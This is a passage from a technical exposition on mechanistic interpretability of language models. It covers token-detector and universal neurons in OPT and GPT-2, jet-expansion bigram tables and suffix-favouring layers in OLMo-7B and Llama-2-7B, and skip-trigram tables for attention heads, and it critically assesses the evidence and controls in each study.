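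Many neurons in the larger models never fired. Voita and colleagues ran the models on over 20 million tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems, Reddit, Hacker News, computer code, legal texts, medical abstracts and other sources. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons stayed at zero on every token. These "dead" neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

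Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal mostly with shallow patterns, such as particular words. The number of these patterns is limited, so a large model can have a separate neuron for some of them. On this view, some of the apparently dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. This is plausible because OPT's training text had 180 billion tokens. A phrase that occurs once in every 100 million tokens would appear about 1,800 times in training but probably not once in the sample.

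But a neuron can also die by accident during training. ReLU has zero gradient for negative inputs, so a neuron whose input is negative on every text receives no updates and stays off. *Stochastic activations* (Lomeli, Douze and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a known weakness of ReLU. Such a neuron isn't reserved for anything, but we can't distinguish it from a detector of something very rare by counting how often it fires.

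### What counts as a detector

For the neurons that did fire, Voita and colleagues used a sample of over 5 million tokens. They call a neuron a token detector if it passes a test with three steps:

1. Between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's firings.
2. Collect every token on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the time.
3. The collected tokens must together account for at least 95% of the firings.

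The second step excludes a neuron that fires only on "school" and only in some contexts. The activations of the remaining neurons depend almost entirely on the current token. Most detectors respond to several forms of one word, and a detector can respond to more than five tokens if the extra ones are rare. One neuron in layer 10 of the largest model responds to eight tokens, all forms of "he", "him" or "himself".

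The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors, a small minority of its neurons, since a single layer has more than 35,000. Smaller models have fewer detectors. In the smaller models, the number of detectors rises over the early layers and then falls, while models with 13 billion parameters or more have many from the first layer.

Each layer mostly detects tokens that no lower layer detects. As a result, the layers of the largest model together have detectors for over 10,000 tokens, though no single layer has them for more than about 1,500. Voita and colleagues compare this to an ensemble, in which different members handle different parts of a task. The strict threshold may exaggerate how little the layers overlap, because it excludes near-detectors, such as a neuron that fires on "school" 90% of the time. A token with a detector in one layer may have near-detectors in several others.

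They also looked for trigram detectors, using the same test with a limit of 50 trigrams instead of five tokens. The n-gram here is the text the neuron responds to and doesn't include the token it predicts. A token detector that raises likely next tokens therefore corresponds to a row in a bigram table, and a trigram detector that does so would correspond to a row in a 4-gram table. The number of trigrams with a detector jumped at 30 billion parameters. This result is harder to interpret, because a detector for one rare token can pass the trigram test too. If the token occurs 40 times in the sample, at most 40 different trigrams end in it, so a neuron that fires on all of them is still within the limit of 50.

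The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons, and its neurons' firing was not comparably concentrated on a few tokens. It applies layer normalisation after each block, whereas the other OPT models apply it before. Architectural differences can thus determine whether such detectors appear.

Some neurons in OPT fire depending on the position in the text, regardless of the words. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together cover all positions, each firing at a different set of them. Voita and colleagues take these position-dependent neurons as evidence that feed-forward layers do more than the key-value account describes.

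### Lowering the token that triggered the neuron

To see how detectors affect the prediction, Voita and colleagues made token lists from the value vectors, as Geva's group had done, but they read the bottom of each list as well as the top. The three examples below are theirs, from the largest model. A hyphen marks a token that continues the current word without a space.

| Layer | Tokens that trigger the neuron | Tokens it raises | Tokens it lowers |
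|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forms of "title" | "-holder", "-holders", "Shot", "sponsor" | Forms of "title", "-category" |
| 5 | Forms of "weather" | "patterns", "conditions", "-proof" | Forms of "weather", "-antry", "-bart" |
| 10 | Forms of "school", and the piece "-chool" | "-girl", "-boy", "-House", "district" | Forms of "school" |

The raised tokens are what one would expect from a bigram table, as in "titleholder", "weather patterns" and "school district". Several are word pieces that complete a compound, such as "-proof" after "weather" and "-girl" after "school". The lowered tokens surprisingly include the ones that activate the neuron. The "school" neuron gives "district" a score of 0.09 and "School" a score of −0.15. Ignoring the final normalisation, each firing raises the logit of "district" relative to that of "School" by 0.24 times the activation.

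Lowering the current token makes sense given where the residual stream starts. OPT, like GPT-2, uses the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. Before any layer has added anything, the logit of the current token t is therefore, up to scaling and the contribution of the position vector,

uₜ · uₜ = |uₜ|²

With nothing else in the stream, the current token's score is the squared length of its own vector, which will usually be larger than that vector's dot product with any other token's. The model would therefore tend to predict "school" after "school". English seldom repeats a word immediately, so later layers have to correct for this, either by adding more to other tokens or by subtracting from the current one. In over 80% of the token detectors, the value vector points away from the triggering tokens, so the correction seems to be at least partly subtraction.

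A random vector would point away from a given token roughly half the time, so 80% is well above chance, but up to a fifth of the detectors don't show the effect. The tokens that trigger a detector are also not always the ones it lowers most. The neuron for "he" and "him" lowers forms of "his" most strongly, and the one for "weather" lowers two unrelated fragments slightly more than "weather" itself.

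Voita and colleagues describe these neurons as removing information about the current token from the residual stream. The projections support only the narrower claim that the neurons lower the token's score. The same information could survive in directions that have little effect on the unembedding's output. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found something like this in a model he trained with the GPT-2 small architecture. Its bottom two layers erase the input token from the directions that represent tokens and store it elsewhere in the stream.

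Voita and colleagues also did not test the effect causally. They could have set the detectors to zero on their trigger tokens and checked whether the current token's logit rose and the correct next token became less likely.

### Neurons that raise or lower whole sets of tokens

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked which neurons reappear when researchers train the same model again from a different random start. They compared neurons across five such runs of GPT-2 medium, using their activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four, averaged the four correlations, and subtracted the average they got after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer. They counted a neuron as universal if the result was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons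 (1.27%) met this threshold, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

The most common universal neurons respond to a single word or word piece, much like OPT's token detectors. They occur mainly in the first two layers, which fits later research that found the parameters for bigram predictions concentrated in the first layer. Many have near-duplicates that respond to the same token but can differ, for example, in whether they respond to "an" as a word, at the start of "anagram" or in the middle of "gigantism".

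Gurnee and colleagues identified another group from weights alone. Instead of reading a neuron's token list, they looked at how its scores are distributed over the whole vocabulary, using the variance and two other statistics. For scores s with mean μ and standard deviation σ, these are

skew = average of ((s − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((s − μ)/σ)⁴

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish three kinds of neuron by how their effects on token scores are distributed across the vocabulary. A prediction neuron raises the scores of a small share of tokens. For example, a neuron that adds 1 to the score of one token in a hundred and nothing to the rest has a skew of about 9.8 and a kurtosis of about 98, compared with 0 and 3 for a bell curve. A suppression neuron lowers scores instead. If the neuron in the example subtracted 1, its kurtosis would stay the same and its skew would be about −9.8. One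 of their prediction neurons raises the scores of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, and a suppression neuron lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening bracket. The third kind, the partition neuron, has high variance and raises the scores of one part of the vocabulary while lowering the rest, for example separating tokens that start with a space from tokens that don't.

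Almost all universal neurons in the later layers belong to one of these kinds. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. This pattern held in all five runs and was largely the same in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

These suppression neurons lower the scores of possible next tokens, whereas OPT's detectors lower the score of the current token. The suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one of those they suppress. For example, a neuron that suppresses years is most active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues think that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that they correct overly strong predictions from the prediction neurons. If so, a suppression neuron's firing doesn't indicate that the tokens it suppresses are unlikely to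 come next.

They did not intervene on prediction or suppression neurons, so this explanation remains untested. They did intervene on two other kinds of neuron. One neuron in the last layer has a large value vector but hardly changes any token's score relative to the others, so a list of the tokens it promotes would not have revealed its effect. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the final normalisation divided the stream by a much larger number. The gaps between the logits shrank and the model became less certain, but the rank of the correct token stayed mostly the same. In the other experiment, they removed a neuron's contribution to the input of one attention head. The head then attended less to the first token of the text and wrote a larger output to the stream.

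A later paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that setting universal neurons to zero as a group changed the model's predictions, and that neurons in early layers seemed to matter most. Zeroing all the other neurons changed the predictions little, which would be surprising if universal neurons were only the few percent that Gurnee and colleagues found. Neither test isolates the neurons that make particular tokens more or less likely.

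### Models without exact zeros

GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, whose output is rarely exactly zero, so Gurnee and colleagues could not just count how often a neuron fires. Instead, they measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activation is explained by whether the current token is, for example, "on". They still found single-token neurons, which suggests that such neurons do not depend on ReLU, even though the OPT test does.

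Newer models pose a bigger problem. Most of them use gated layers, in which a neuron has two key vectors, g and k, and its activation is a product:

a = SiLU(g · x) (k · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose g · x is −2 and k · x is 3. With ReLU, the activation would be zero. With SiLU, it is about −0.24 × 3 = −0.72, so the neuron subtracts about 0.72 times its value vector from the residual stream. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) confirms that layers of this type have no strictly zero activations, although many are small enough to count as effectively inactive.

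The sign of an activation matters as much as the missing zeros. In gated models, Oskin found that nearly half of the components carrying a prediction had negative activations. A test that records only whether a neuron fired could not distinguish cases where it raises a token's score from cases where it lowers it. Even small negative values can affect the prediction. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B that normally weakens the prediction "again". When "again" is a plausible next word, as after "once", the gate is slightly negative and the neuron strengthens the prediction instead.

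Gerstner and Schütze also question whether the findings about suppression carry over to other models. They compared the input and output weights of every neuron in 12 gated models and found that neurons that subtract the direction they detect occur mostly in the last layers. In OPT, the neurons that suppress the tokens that trigger them are in early layers, and in GPT-2 the neurons that subtract their input direction are mostly early too. The comparison is loose because the direction a neuron detects need not represent the current token, and they did no ablations. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that a Llama or Gemma model removes the current token the way OPT seems to.

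Shabalin and Piotrowski adapt the firing test by splitting each gated neuron into two features by sign and counting a feature as on only if it is among the 50 or so strongest in its layer at that token. This restores a yes-or-no answer, but the answer depends on the activations of other neurons, and a different cut-off would give a different number of detectors. They found that the best neuron for a two-word phrase almost never fires most strongly on that phrase, which is evidence against n-gram detectors in dense gated models but does not rule out single-token detectors. Those may be less selective than in OPT, since *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) presents a neuron in Gemma-2-2B whose gate responds to expressions of time, to negation and to terms from interface programming.

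Developers gave up ReLU's exact zeros to get better predictions. In a comparison by Lomeli and colleagues, a gated model with 3 billion parameters reached a loss of 1.974 on held-out text with SiLU and 2.043 with ReLU, where lower is better. Training with a random mix of the two functions and switching to ReLU for the last 5% of steps lowered the ReLU loss to 1.992, and over 90% of activations can be zero in models that run on ReLU. Some recent models use a squared ReLU, which also gives exact zeros and never goes negative. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of activations are zero in one of them, Nemotron-H-8B, so the OPT test could run on that model without a new threshold.

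## Feed-forward layers that favour suffixes in OLMo-7B and Llama-2-7B

Geva's group found that a feed-forward layer's output usually has a different top token from any of its neurons, so a layer could behave like an n-gram table even if none of its neurons did. In *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) extracted such tables from whole layers of Llama-2-7B (2023) and OLMo-7B (2024), two open models with 7 billion parameters each. They report that some layers favour particular suffixes, such as "-ing" or "-ly". Their method needs no text, because it computes a layer's response to every token in the vocabulary directly from the weights. They first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*.

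### Taylor expansions and jets

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen base point by a polynomial. For a function f of one number and a base point a,

f(x) ≈ f(a) + f′(a)(x − a) + ½ f″(a)(x − a)² + …

The order of the expansion is the highest power of (x − a) it includes. For f(x) = x² and a = 3, the order-zero expansion is the constant 9, the order-one expansion adds the slope term 6(x − 3), and the order-two expansion is exact. A low-order expansion can be very wrong far from its base point a. At x = 3.1, orders zero and one give 9 and 9.6, close to the true value of 9.61. At x = 10, they give 9 and 51, but the true value is 100.

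The jet of order k is a function that takes a base point and returns this polynomial, to order k, around that point. In a transformer, the base points are vectors, and they can depend on the input. For example, a base point can be the embedding of the current token, whichever token that is. The expansion is then a function from tokens to outputs, which one can evaluate for the whole vocabulary.

### Splitting a two-block network into four paths

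Chen and colleagues explain the method on a network with two blocks, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. Let F₁ be an attention block, F₂ a feed-forward layer, e the embeddings at all positions, and D the last step of the model, which normalises the stream and applies the unembedding. Then

logits = D(e + F₁(e) + F₂(e + F₁(e)))

The last term is difficult because F₂ is not linear. The feed-forward layer receives the sum of the embedding and the attention output, and its output does not split into a part for each.

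To split it anyway, write a for e and b for F₁(e), and choose a weight w between 0 and 1. Trivially,

F₂(a + b) = w F₂(a + b) + (1 − w) F₂(a + b)

Now replace the first copy of F₂(a + b) with its expansion around a, and the second with its expansion around b. At order zero this gives

F₂(a + b) ≈ w F₂(a) + (1 − w) F₂(b)

The size of the error depends on the function, the order and the weights. Suppose F₂ is a single ReLU, a is 3 and b is −1. The true output is ReLU(3 − 1) = 2. At order zero with equal weights, the split gives half of ReLU(3) plus half of ReLU(−1), which is 1.5, an error of 0.5. At order one, with all the weight on the expansion around 3, it gives 3 + 1 × (−1) = 2, which is exact. Chen and colleagues prove that order-one expansions can be exact for any residual network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU. Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B have gated activations, attention and normalisation,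 so the proof doesn't cover them.

The final step D receives a sum too, so the same trick applies again, with four weights that add up to 1:

logits = w₁ D(e) + w₂ D(F₁(e)) + w₃ D(w F₂(e)) + w₄ D((1 − w) F₂(F₁(e))) + δ

Chen and colleagues call the first four terms jet paths and δ the remainder.

| Path | Route from input to output | Tokens it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| D(e) | Embedding straight to unembedding | Current token |
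| D(F₁(e)) | Attention only | Current and earlier tokens |
| D(w F₂(e)) | Feed-forward layer only | Current token |
| D((1 − w) F₂(F₁(e))) | Attention, then feed-forward layer | Current and earlier tokens |

Two of the four paths depend on nothing but the current token, so each of them is a bigram table.

The equation holds exactly for any weights, because δ is whatever the paths leave out. But any four functions would satisfy an equation of this form with a suitable δ, so the equation alone doesn't show that the paths resemble anything the model does. Chen and colleagues accept this, and describe their expansions as rewritings meant to help interpretation rather than as approximations. If every block were linear, δ would be zero at order one and above. In general it doesn't vanish at higher orders, because the base points stay fixed. The expansion of F₂ around e has to hold at e + F₁(e),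 which differs from e by the attention block's entire output.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* describes a way to rewrite a model's computation on a given text as a linear system that reproduces the output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. Each new text needs its own linear system. A single table of jet bigrams covers every possible current token, but it leaves most of the computation in the remainder δ.

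A model with L blocks has 2ᴸ paths. OLMo-7B and Llama-2-7B each have 32 layers with two blocks per layer, so each model has 2⁶⁴ paths, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Nobody can examine them all, and Chen and colleagues study only a few of the shortest.

### The logit lens is the order-zero case

The logit lens fits into this scheme easily. Let h be the residual stream partway up the model and H the stream after the last layer. The model's logits are D(H), and expanding D around h gives

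D(H) ≈ D(h) + D′(h)(H − h) + …

At order zero only D(h) is left, which is the logit lens.

Chen and colleagues used this to revisit a known failure by running the lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, with the input "new simple neural architecture, the Transformer". For each of the first 20 of the model's 32 layers, the top token was "Supporters" at all eight positions. Even after layer 31, only three of the eight top tokens matched the model's final ones. In GPT-2 large, given the same input, the lens's top token after "neural" changed from "neural" to "networks" and then "network" within the first ten layers, and "network" was also the model's final prediction.

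GPT-Neo's results were very different at order one, where five of the eight top tokens after layer 1 already matched the final ones, including "network" after "neural". Chen and colleagues suggest that the higher orders may trace indirect effects of early layers that the logit lens misses.

The formula suggests a simpler explanation, because its order-one term contains H − h, which is everything the later layers add. At layer 1 this is the output of the 31 layers still to come, so the correction brings the model's eventual answer into the reading. The top tokens also barely change with depth, as layers 2 to 23 all give the same eight. The order-one lens therefore gives little reason to think that GPT-Neo already predicts "network" at its first layer. The experiment does show that the order-zero reading can be useless on one model and sensible on another, which matters here because the bigram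 tables are order-zero readings too.

### How large the remainder is

For readings of particular texts, Chen and colleagues measured the remainder by the cosine similarity between the expansion's logits and the model's. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of two vectors and is 1 when they point in the same direction. They chose it because the plain difference between the two sets of logits depends heavily on the input. Averaged over 100 sentences, the similarity was mostly between 0.85 and 1 for two sizes of GPT-2 and for GPT-Neo-2.7B. In their main example, an order-one expansion of GPT-Neo around each layer's output reached 0.993 and had the same top token as the model at all eight positions.

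A high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee this, though. On the same sentence, an order-one expansion of the smallest GPT-2 had a printed cosine similarity of 1.000 but agreed with the model on only one of the top eight tokens. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the cosine similarity but not the probabilities. Suppose three tokens have logits of −100, −101 and −103, and an expansion gives −103, −101 and −100. The order is reversed, but the cosine similarity is 0.9997. If most logits in a model share a large offset, almost any expansion that reproduces the offset will score close to 1.

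These measurements also don't extend to the bigram tables. Chen and colleagues expect the remainder to be large for these tables, since the model does far more than predict a token from the one before it. They argue that a path can still be informative if it isolates a coherent part of the computation, and compare this to a Fourier transform that captures only some of a signal's frequencies.

### A bigram table for every feed-forward layer

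The path that gives a feed-forward layer's bigram table skips all the attention heads and all the other feed-forward layers. To compute the table for layer l:

1. Take the embedding of a token x.
2. Feed it straight into layer l, including the layer's own input normalisation.
3. Apply the final normalisation and the unembedding to the layer's output alone.
4. Record the score of every token i as a continuation of x.

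Repeating this for every x fills the table. In a formula, with N for the final normalisation,

score(x, i) = uᵢ · N(Fₗ(eₓ))

where a constant weight, which doesn't affect the order of the scores, is left out. A softmax over the scores for a given x turns them into bigram probabilities. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so each layer gives about a billion scores, and Chen and colleagues computed them with matrix multiplications on ordinary processors. In the 2024 preprint, Chen and colleagues set positional embeddings aside. This makes no difference to the feed-forward tables of Llama-2 and OLMo, where position enters only through the attention heads.

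Unlike a neuron's token list, the table also draws on the key vectors, so it covers which current tokens lead to which continuations.

Its main weakness is the second step. The bigram path feeds layer 19 the embedding alone, but on real text the layer receives the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. The layer never received the bare embedding in training, and it may be very unlike the layer's normal input. In Oskin's model, for example, the bottom two layers move the input token to other directions in the stream, and a later layer would have to read it from those directions. The table is an order-zero expansion around the embedding, and the real stream moves further from the embedding with each layer. The reading is therefore most plausible for layer 1, whose normal input differs from the bare embedding only by one attention block's output.

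The third step also discards the size of a layer's output, because the final normalisation divides each vector by its own size. A layer that adds almost nothing to the stream therefore gets as confident a table as one that dominates it. Direct logit attribution avoids this by dividing every component's output by the size of the whole stream. The comparison with Fourier analysis fails here, because a Fourier transform gives the strength of each frequency in the signal.

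The tables contain recognisable language. Chen and colleagues print 18 of the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs in Llama-2-7B, taking roughly every 50th. They include "more" followed by "than", "system" by "atically", "trust" by "ees" and "Bach" by "elor". Sixteen of the 18 pairs form a single word or part of one. Most of the top entries therefore seem to rejoin words that the tokeniser split, a simpler task than applying a grammatical rule.

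Further training changes the tables in ways that fit the new training data. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama-2 on program code. The same kind of sample from one version of Code Llama includes "get" followed by "ters", and the sample from the version specialised in Python includes "**" followed by "kwargs", a common piece of Python syntax. Ordinary word completions still make up most of both samples.

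Chen and colleagues also tried to measure toxic knowledge by adding up the bigram probabilities of pairs from a list of toxic terms. The sum fell only from 0.03445 in Llama-2-7B to 0.03377 in its chat version, which Meta trained further on human feedback. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic output, the score fell from 21.25 to 0. Chen and colleagues conclude that the chat training hides toxic associations rather than erasing them. They also note that with a strongly suggestive context before a prompt, the chat model produced toxic text 84% of the time, close to the original model's 88%. The bigram sums are weak support for this conclusion, because chat training could change how a model responds to a conversation without changing any route that depends on a single token. The sums also differ between versions of the work. The slides for *Jet Expansions*, a conference talk by Chen, Xu and colleagues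 (2026), give 0.102 and 0.093 for the same two models, a fall of 9% instead of 2%.

### The suffix layers

Chen and colleagues read the top pairs in each layer's table and identified nine layers with what they call linguistic functions. They then removed each layer and recorded how the logit of the favoured token changed. A hyphen marks a token that continues the current word.

| Model | Feed-forward layer | Favoured next token | Change in its logit after removal |
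|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1 | "-ly" | −4.19 |
| OLMo-7B | 1 | "else" | −3.35 |
| OLMo-7B | 3 | "-ing" | −0.58 |
| OLMo-7B | 9 | "-'t" | −9.73 |
| OLMo-7B | 17 | "than" | −4.26 |
| OLMo-7B | 19 | "-s" | −7.42 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6 | "-ing" | −14.61 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 | "-es" | −3.55 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18 | "-ing" | −9.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18 | "-ity" | −11.93 |
| Llama-2-7B | 19 | "-ly" | −9.14 |

The layer numbers may be off by one, because Chen and colleagues don't say whether they count layers from zero. In a similar study of attention heads in the same paper, the numbering in the text and the table differs by one (head 1 in the text is head 2 in the table).

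All 11 logits fell, and Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the tables help to identify the layers' roles. If some had risen, the readings would be doubtful. But all of them could have fallen for several reasons even if the layers had no special connection with these endings.

Removing a layer takes away the direct contribution to the output that the bigram table describes, but it also changes the input of every later block. A logit may therefore fall because the later blocks no longer work properly. Chen and colleagues call the intervention "removing" the component, which suggests that they replaced its output with zeros. In Li and Janson's tests on GPT-2 small, most of the damage from zero ablation came from the unfamiliar input it created for the rest of the network, though those tests used a different task and mostly ablated components much smaller than a whole layer.

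The largest drop in the table, 14.61 for "-ing" without layer 6 of Llama-2-7B, fits this worry. If the other logits stayed the same, it would divide the odds of "-ing" against any other token by about 2.2 million. It seems more likely that removing the layer badly damages the model and changes many other logits than that the layer really contributes this much to a suffix. The table can't settle this because it gives raw logits, and an equal drop in every token's logit would leave the probabilities unchanged.

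It would help to know how removing the same layer affects unrelated tokens and how removing other layers affects "-ing", but Chen and colleagues report neither control. They also don't report how many pairs they tested for each suffix or which tokens came first in the pairs, so each figure could be an average or a single case. They don't say how many of a layer's top pairs had to share an ending before they assigned the layer a role, or whether they tried to find roles for the other 55 layers.

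Some of the missing controls would be easy to run. For Llama-2-7B, the table has four layers and four different suffixes, and Chen and colleagues report five of the 16 combinations. They don't report, for example, the effect of removing layer 19 on "-ing" or of removing layer 6 on "-ly". For OLMo-7B, they report six of 30. The case for specialised layers would be much stronger if the logits hardly fell in the unreported combinations, and very weak if they fell about as much there as in the reported ones.

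Chen and colleagues also measured each change on an input that is unusual for a language model, the n-gram's own first tokens. Their worked example is the logit of "s" after "Lemma let". For a pair, the entire input would be a single token, with no earlier words for the attention heads to use. In a full sentence, the surrounding words could matter more than the stem to the choice of ending, so a layer that is important for "-ing" after a lone verb may matter less there.

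### Shared functions and overdetermination

The paper's text gives layer 3 of OLMo-7B, which favours "-ing", as its leading example of a suffix layer, but this layer has the smallest effect in the table. Removing it lowers the score for "-ing" by 0.58, which divides the odds of "-ing" against a token with an unchanged score by about 1.8. The model therefore keeps most of whatever preference for "-ing" it had.

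Chen and colleagues' reply to results like this is that they don't claim each function has its own layer. The talk describes a layer as "a building brick, not a knowledge brick". Layers 6 and 18 of Llama-2-7B both favour "-ing", and Chen and colleagues suggest that several layers may work together on one function. A single layer can also have several functions, as layer 1 of OLMo-7B does with "-ly" and "else".

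The other reply is overdetermination, meaning that several components each suffice for the same result, so removing one changes little. They think the effects probably differ so much in size because of this and because they examined only some of the possible paths.

Overdetermination is a real possibility, and it would make −0.58 an underestimate of what layer 3 can do. But it fits the rest of the table poorly. The one function they found in two layers is "-ing" in Llama-2-7B, and removing either layer had a large effect, in one case the largest of all. In OLMo-7B, where the effect was small, they list no second "-ing" layer that could serve as a backup.

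The reply also makes the interpretation hard to refute if large drops count as support and small ones as overdetermination. Removing suspected partners together would test it better. If another layer in OLMo-7B backs up layer 3, removing both should lower "-ing" by much more than the two separate drops combined. Chen and colleagues report no joint removals. They describe their experiments as "mainly observational" and the interventions as preliminary, which seems right. The evidence that layer 3 matters for "-ing" is a list of high-scoring pairs, computed from an input the layer doesn't normally receive, and a small drop whose specificity is unknown.

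The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the layers affect these endings somehow. Logits fell for every token identified in the tables, some by a lot, and someone who had read the tables could have named those tokens in advance. It is still unclear whether the layers act through the short path from embedding to layer to output. Direct logit attribution on ordinary sentences would be a natural way to find out.

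### How OLMo's bigrams grew during training

OLMo's developers also released intermediate versions of the model, so Chen and colleagues could compute bigram scores at different stages of training. Training ran for 555,000 steps and about 2.5 trillion tokens. At the start the weights are random, and so are the top pairs, which include "yaml Adam" and "ICUirling". By step 100,000, phrases such as "at least" and "its own" are near the top, though "VENT thanks" is still in fifth place. From about step 200,000, the top ten are almost all familiar combinations.

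Three pairs developed quite differently. One is "&" followed by "amp", the start of the HTML code for an ampersand.

| Training step | Tokens processed (billions) | Rank of "at least" | Rank of "&" + "amp" | Rank of "make sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 442 | 2 | Below 10 | Below 10 |
| 200,000 | 885 | 1 | 3 | Below 10 |
| 300,000 | 1,327 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 400,000 | 1,769 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 555,000 | 2,455 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

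The score of "at least" rose quickly to a very high level and then fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the phrase first and the many other continuations of "at" later. That would be an improvement, since a good bigram table shouldn't put most of its probability for "at" on "least". The score of the ampersand code rose gradually and levelled off. In web text, "amp" follows "&" so regularly that there was no reason for the score to fall. The score of "make sure" rose the most slowly of the three and was still rising when training ended, possibly because many words can follow "make" and many can come before "sure".

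The score on one path can also fall because other parts of the model now make the prediction instead. For example, the score for "at least" could fall on a short path while the full model still predicted the phrase equally well. One would have to compare the curves with the full model's probabilities at the same steps to tell these explanations apart.

Chen and colleagues also measured what share of the final model's top 1,000 pairs were already in the top 1,000 at earlier stages of training. This share kept rising steadily long after step 50,000, though the model's average prediction error improved only slightly from that point. They conclude that bigram tables can reveal learning that doesn't show up in the average error. However, the share has to reach 100% at the last step, because the final model is compared with itself. Any ranking that drifts slowly would produce a rising curve, whether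 or not the later rankings are better.

Their other group measure avoids this circularity by using Dolma, OLMo's training data. For each of the top 1,000 pairs, they multiplied the path's probability for the second token by the first token's frequency in Dolma, and summed the results. The total grew during training, as expected if the model was learning real word pairs. But this measure uses only the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding, which bypasses every feed-forward layer. None of the published curves tracks a layer from the suffix table, so it isn't known when layer 3 of OLMo-7B began to favour "-ing", or whether that preference was still growing when training ended.

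## Attention heads in OLMo-7B that complete phrases and dates

A feed-forward layer on its own can't use the word "for" to predict "purposes" two tokens later, but an attention head can. In the study that produced the suffix tables, Chen and colleagues also read phrase patterns from the weights of four attention heads in OLMo-7B. Removing each head separately lowered the logits of the predicted tokens, but three of the four drops were smaller than 0.01.

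### Two tables for each head

Elhage and colleagues showed that an attention head's computation can be separated into two parts. The query-key matrix product determines which earlier tokens a position attends to, and the output-value matrix product determines how a token changes the logits once the head attends to it.

Take a model with one layer of attention heads and nothing else, and ignore normalisation and position. Write e(a) for the embedding of token a and u(c) for the unembedding vector of token c. The head's score for attending from the current token b to an earlier token a is

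q(b, a) = (W_Q e(b)) · (W_K e(a))

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. A softmax over all the tokens so far turns these scores into attention weights:

A(b, a) = exp(q(b, a)) / Σⱼ exp(q(b, aⱼ))

If the head put all its attention on a, it would change the logit of a possible next token c by

o(a, c) = u(c) · (W_O W_V e(a))

where W_V produces the value vector and W_O is the output matrix. In practice the head spreads its attention, so it adds Σⱼ A(b, aⱼ) o(aⱼ, c) to the logit of c.

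Both q and o depend only on a pair of tokens, so each is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Together they give the skip-trigrams, in which a token a that occurs somewhere before the current token b adds A(b, a) o(a, c) to the logit of c.

Suppose the text is "both big cats", and from "cats" the head gives "both" a score of 2 and gives "big" and "cats" scores of 0. The attention weight on "both" is then exp(2) / (exp(2) + 2), or 0.79. If "both" raises "and" by 3 under full attention, it raises "and" by 2.4 here. If the text had another earlier token that also scored 2, the weight on "both" would fall to 0.44, and its contribution to "and" would fall to 1.3. A skip-trigram has no fixed strength, because the attention weight on one token depends on the scores of all the others. In this simple model, the two tables describe the head completely, which a list of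 skip-trigrams with one score each cannot do.

### Crossed skip-trigrams

Splitting a head into two tables also limits what it can store. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that stores both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The current token ("in" or "at") affects how much attention "keep" receives, but not which next tokens "keep" promotes, so the head must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

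The formula shows why. The amount by which an earlier token a favours one continuation, c, over another, d, is

A(b, a) (o(a, c) − o(a, d))

Attention weights are never negative, so changing b can make this preference stronger or weaker but can't reverse it. If "keep" favours "mind" over "bay" when the current token is "in", it can't favour "bay" over "mind" when the current token is "at".

Another mechanism has to distinguish "keep in mind" from "keep at bay". The direct path from embedding to unembedding can do this by raising the logit of "bay" more after "at" than after "in". A pair of heads can also do it if one attends to "keep" only from "in" and promotes "mind", while the other attends to "keep" only from "at" and promotes "bay". In a full transformer, a later feed-forward layer can also respond to the combination of "keep" and "at".

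For some patterns, the crossed versions are harmless. Many words can fill the gap in "for … purposes" ("for tax purposes", "for research purposes"), so promoting "purposes" after "for" is useful regardless of the word in between. One would expect a single head to store such phrase templates well.

### Jet trigrams

To look for such patterns in OLMo-7B, Chen and colleagues extended their jet expansions from pairs of tokens to triples. A jet trigram comes from a path that runs from the embeddings through one attention layer to the unembedding and skips everything else. The procedure is:

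1. Take the embeddings of two tokens, an earlier one and the current one.
2. Feed them into the chosen attention layer and isolate what the earlier token contributes.
3. Apply the final normalisation and the unembedding to the result.
4. Record the score of every token in the vocabulary as the third token.

Repeating this for every pair of tokens gives a table of triples. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this table has 125 trillion entries. The two tables from Elhage and colleagues together have 5 billion, but using them still requires computing the attention weights for each text.

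The input is less of a problem here than it was for the suffix tables, because the heads in this study are all in the first attention layer, whose normal input is exactly the token embeddings.

Chen and colleagues set positional embeddings aside in their preprint, which causes more trouble for attention heads than for the feed-forward tables. Without these embeddings, a head would attend from "use" to "for" equally strongly whether the words are adjacent or a page apart. The later paper says a jet trigram can represent either a contiguous trigram or a skip-trigram, depending on how the model encodes position.

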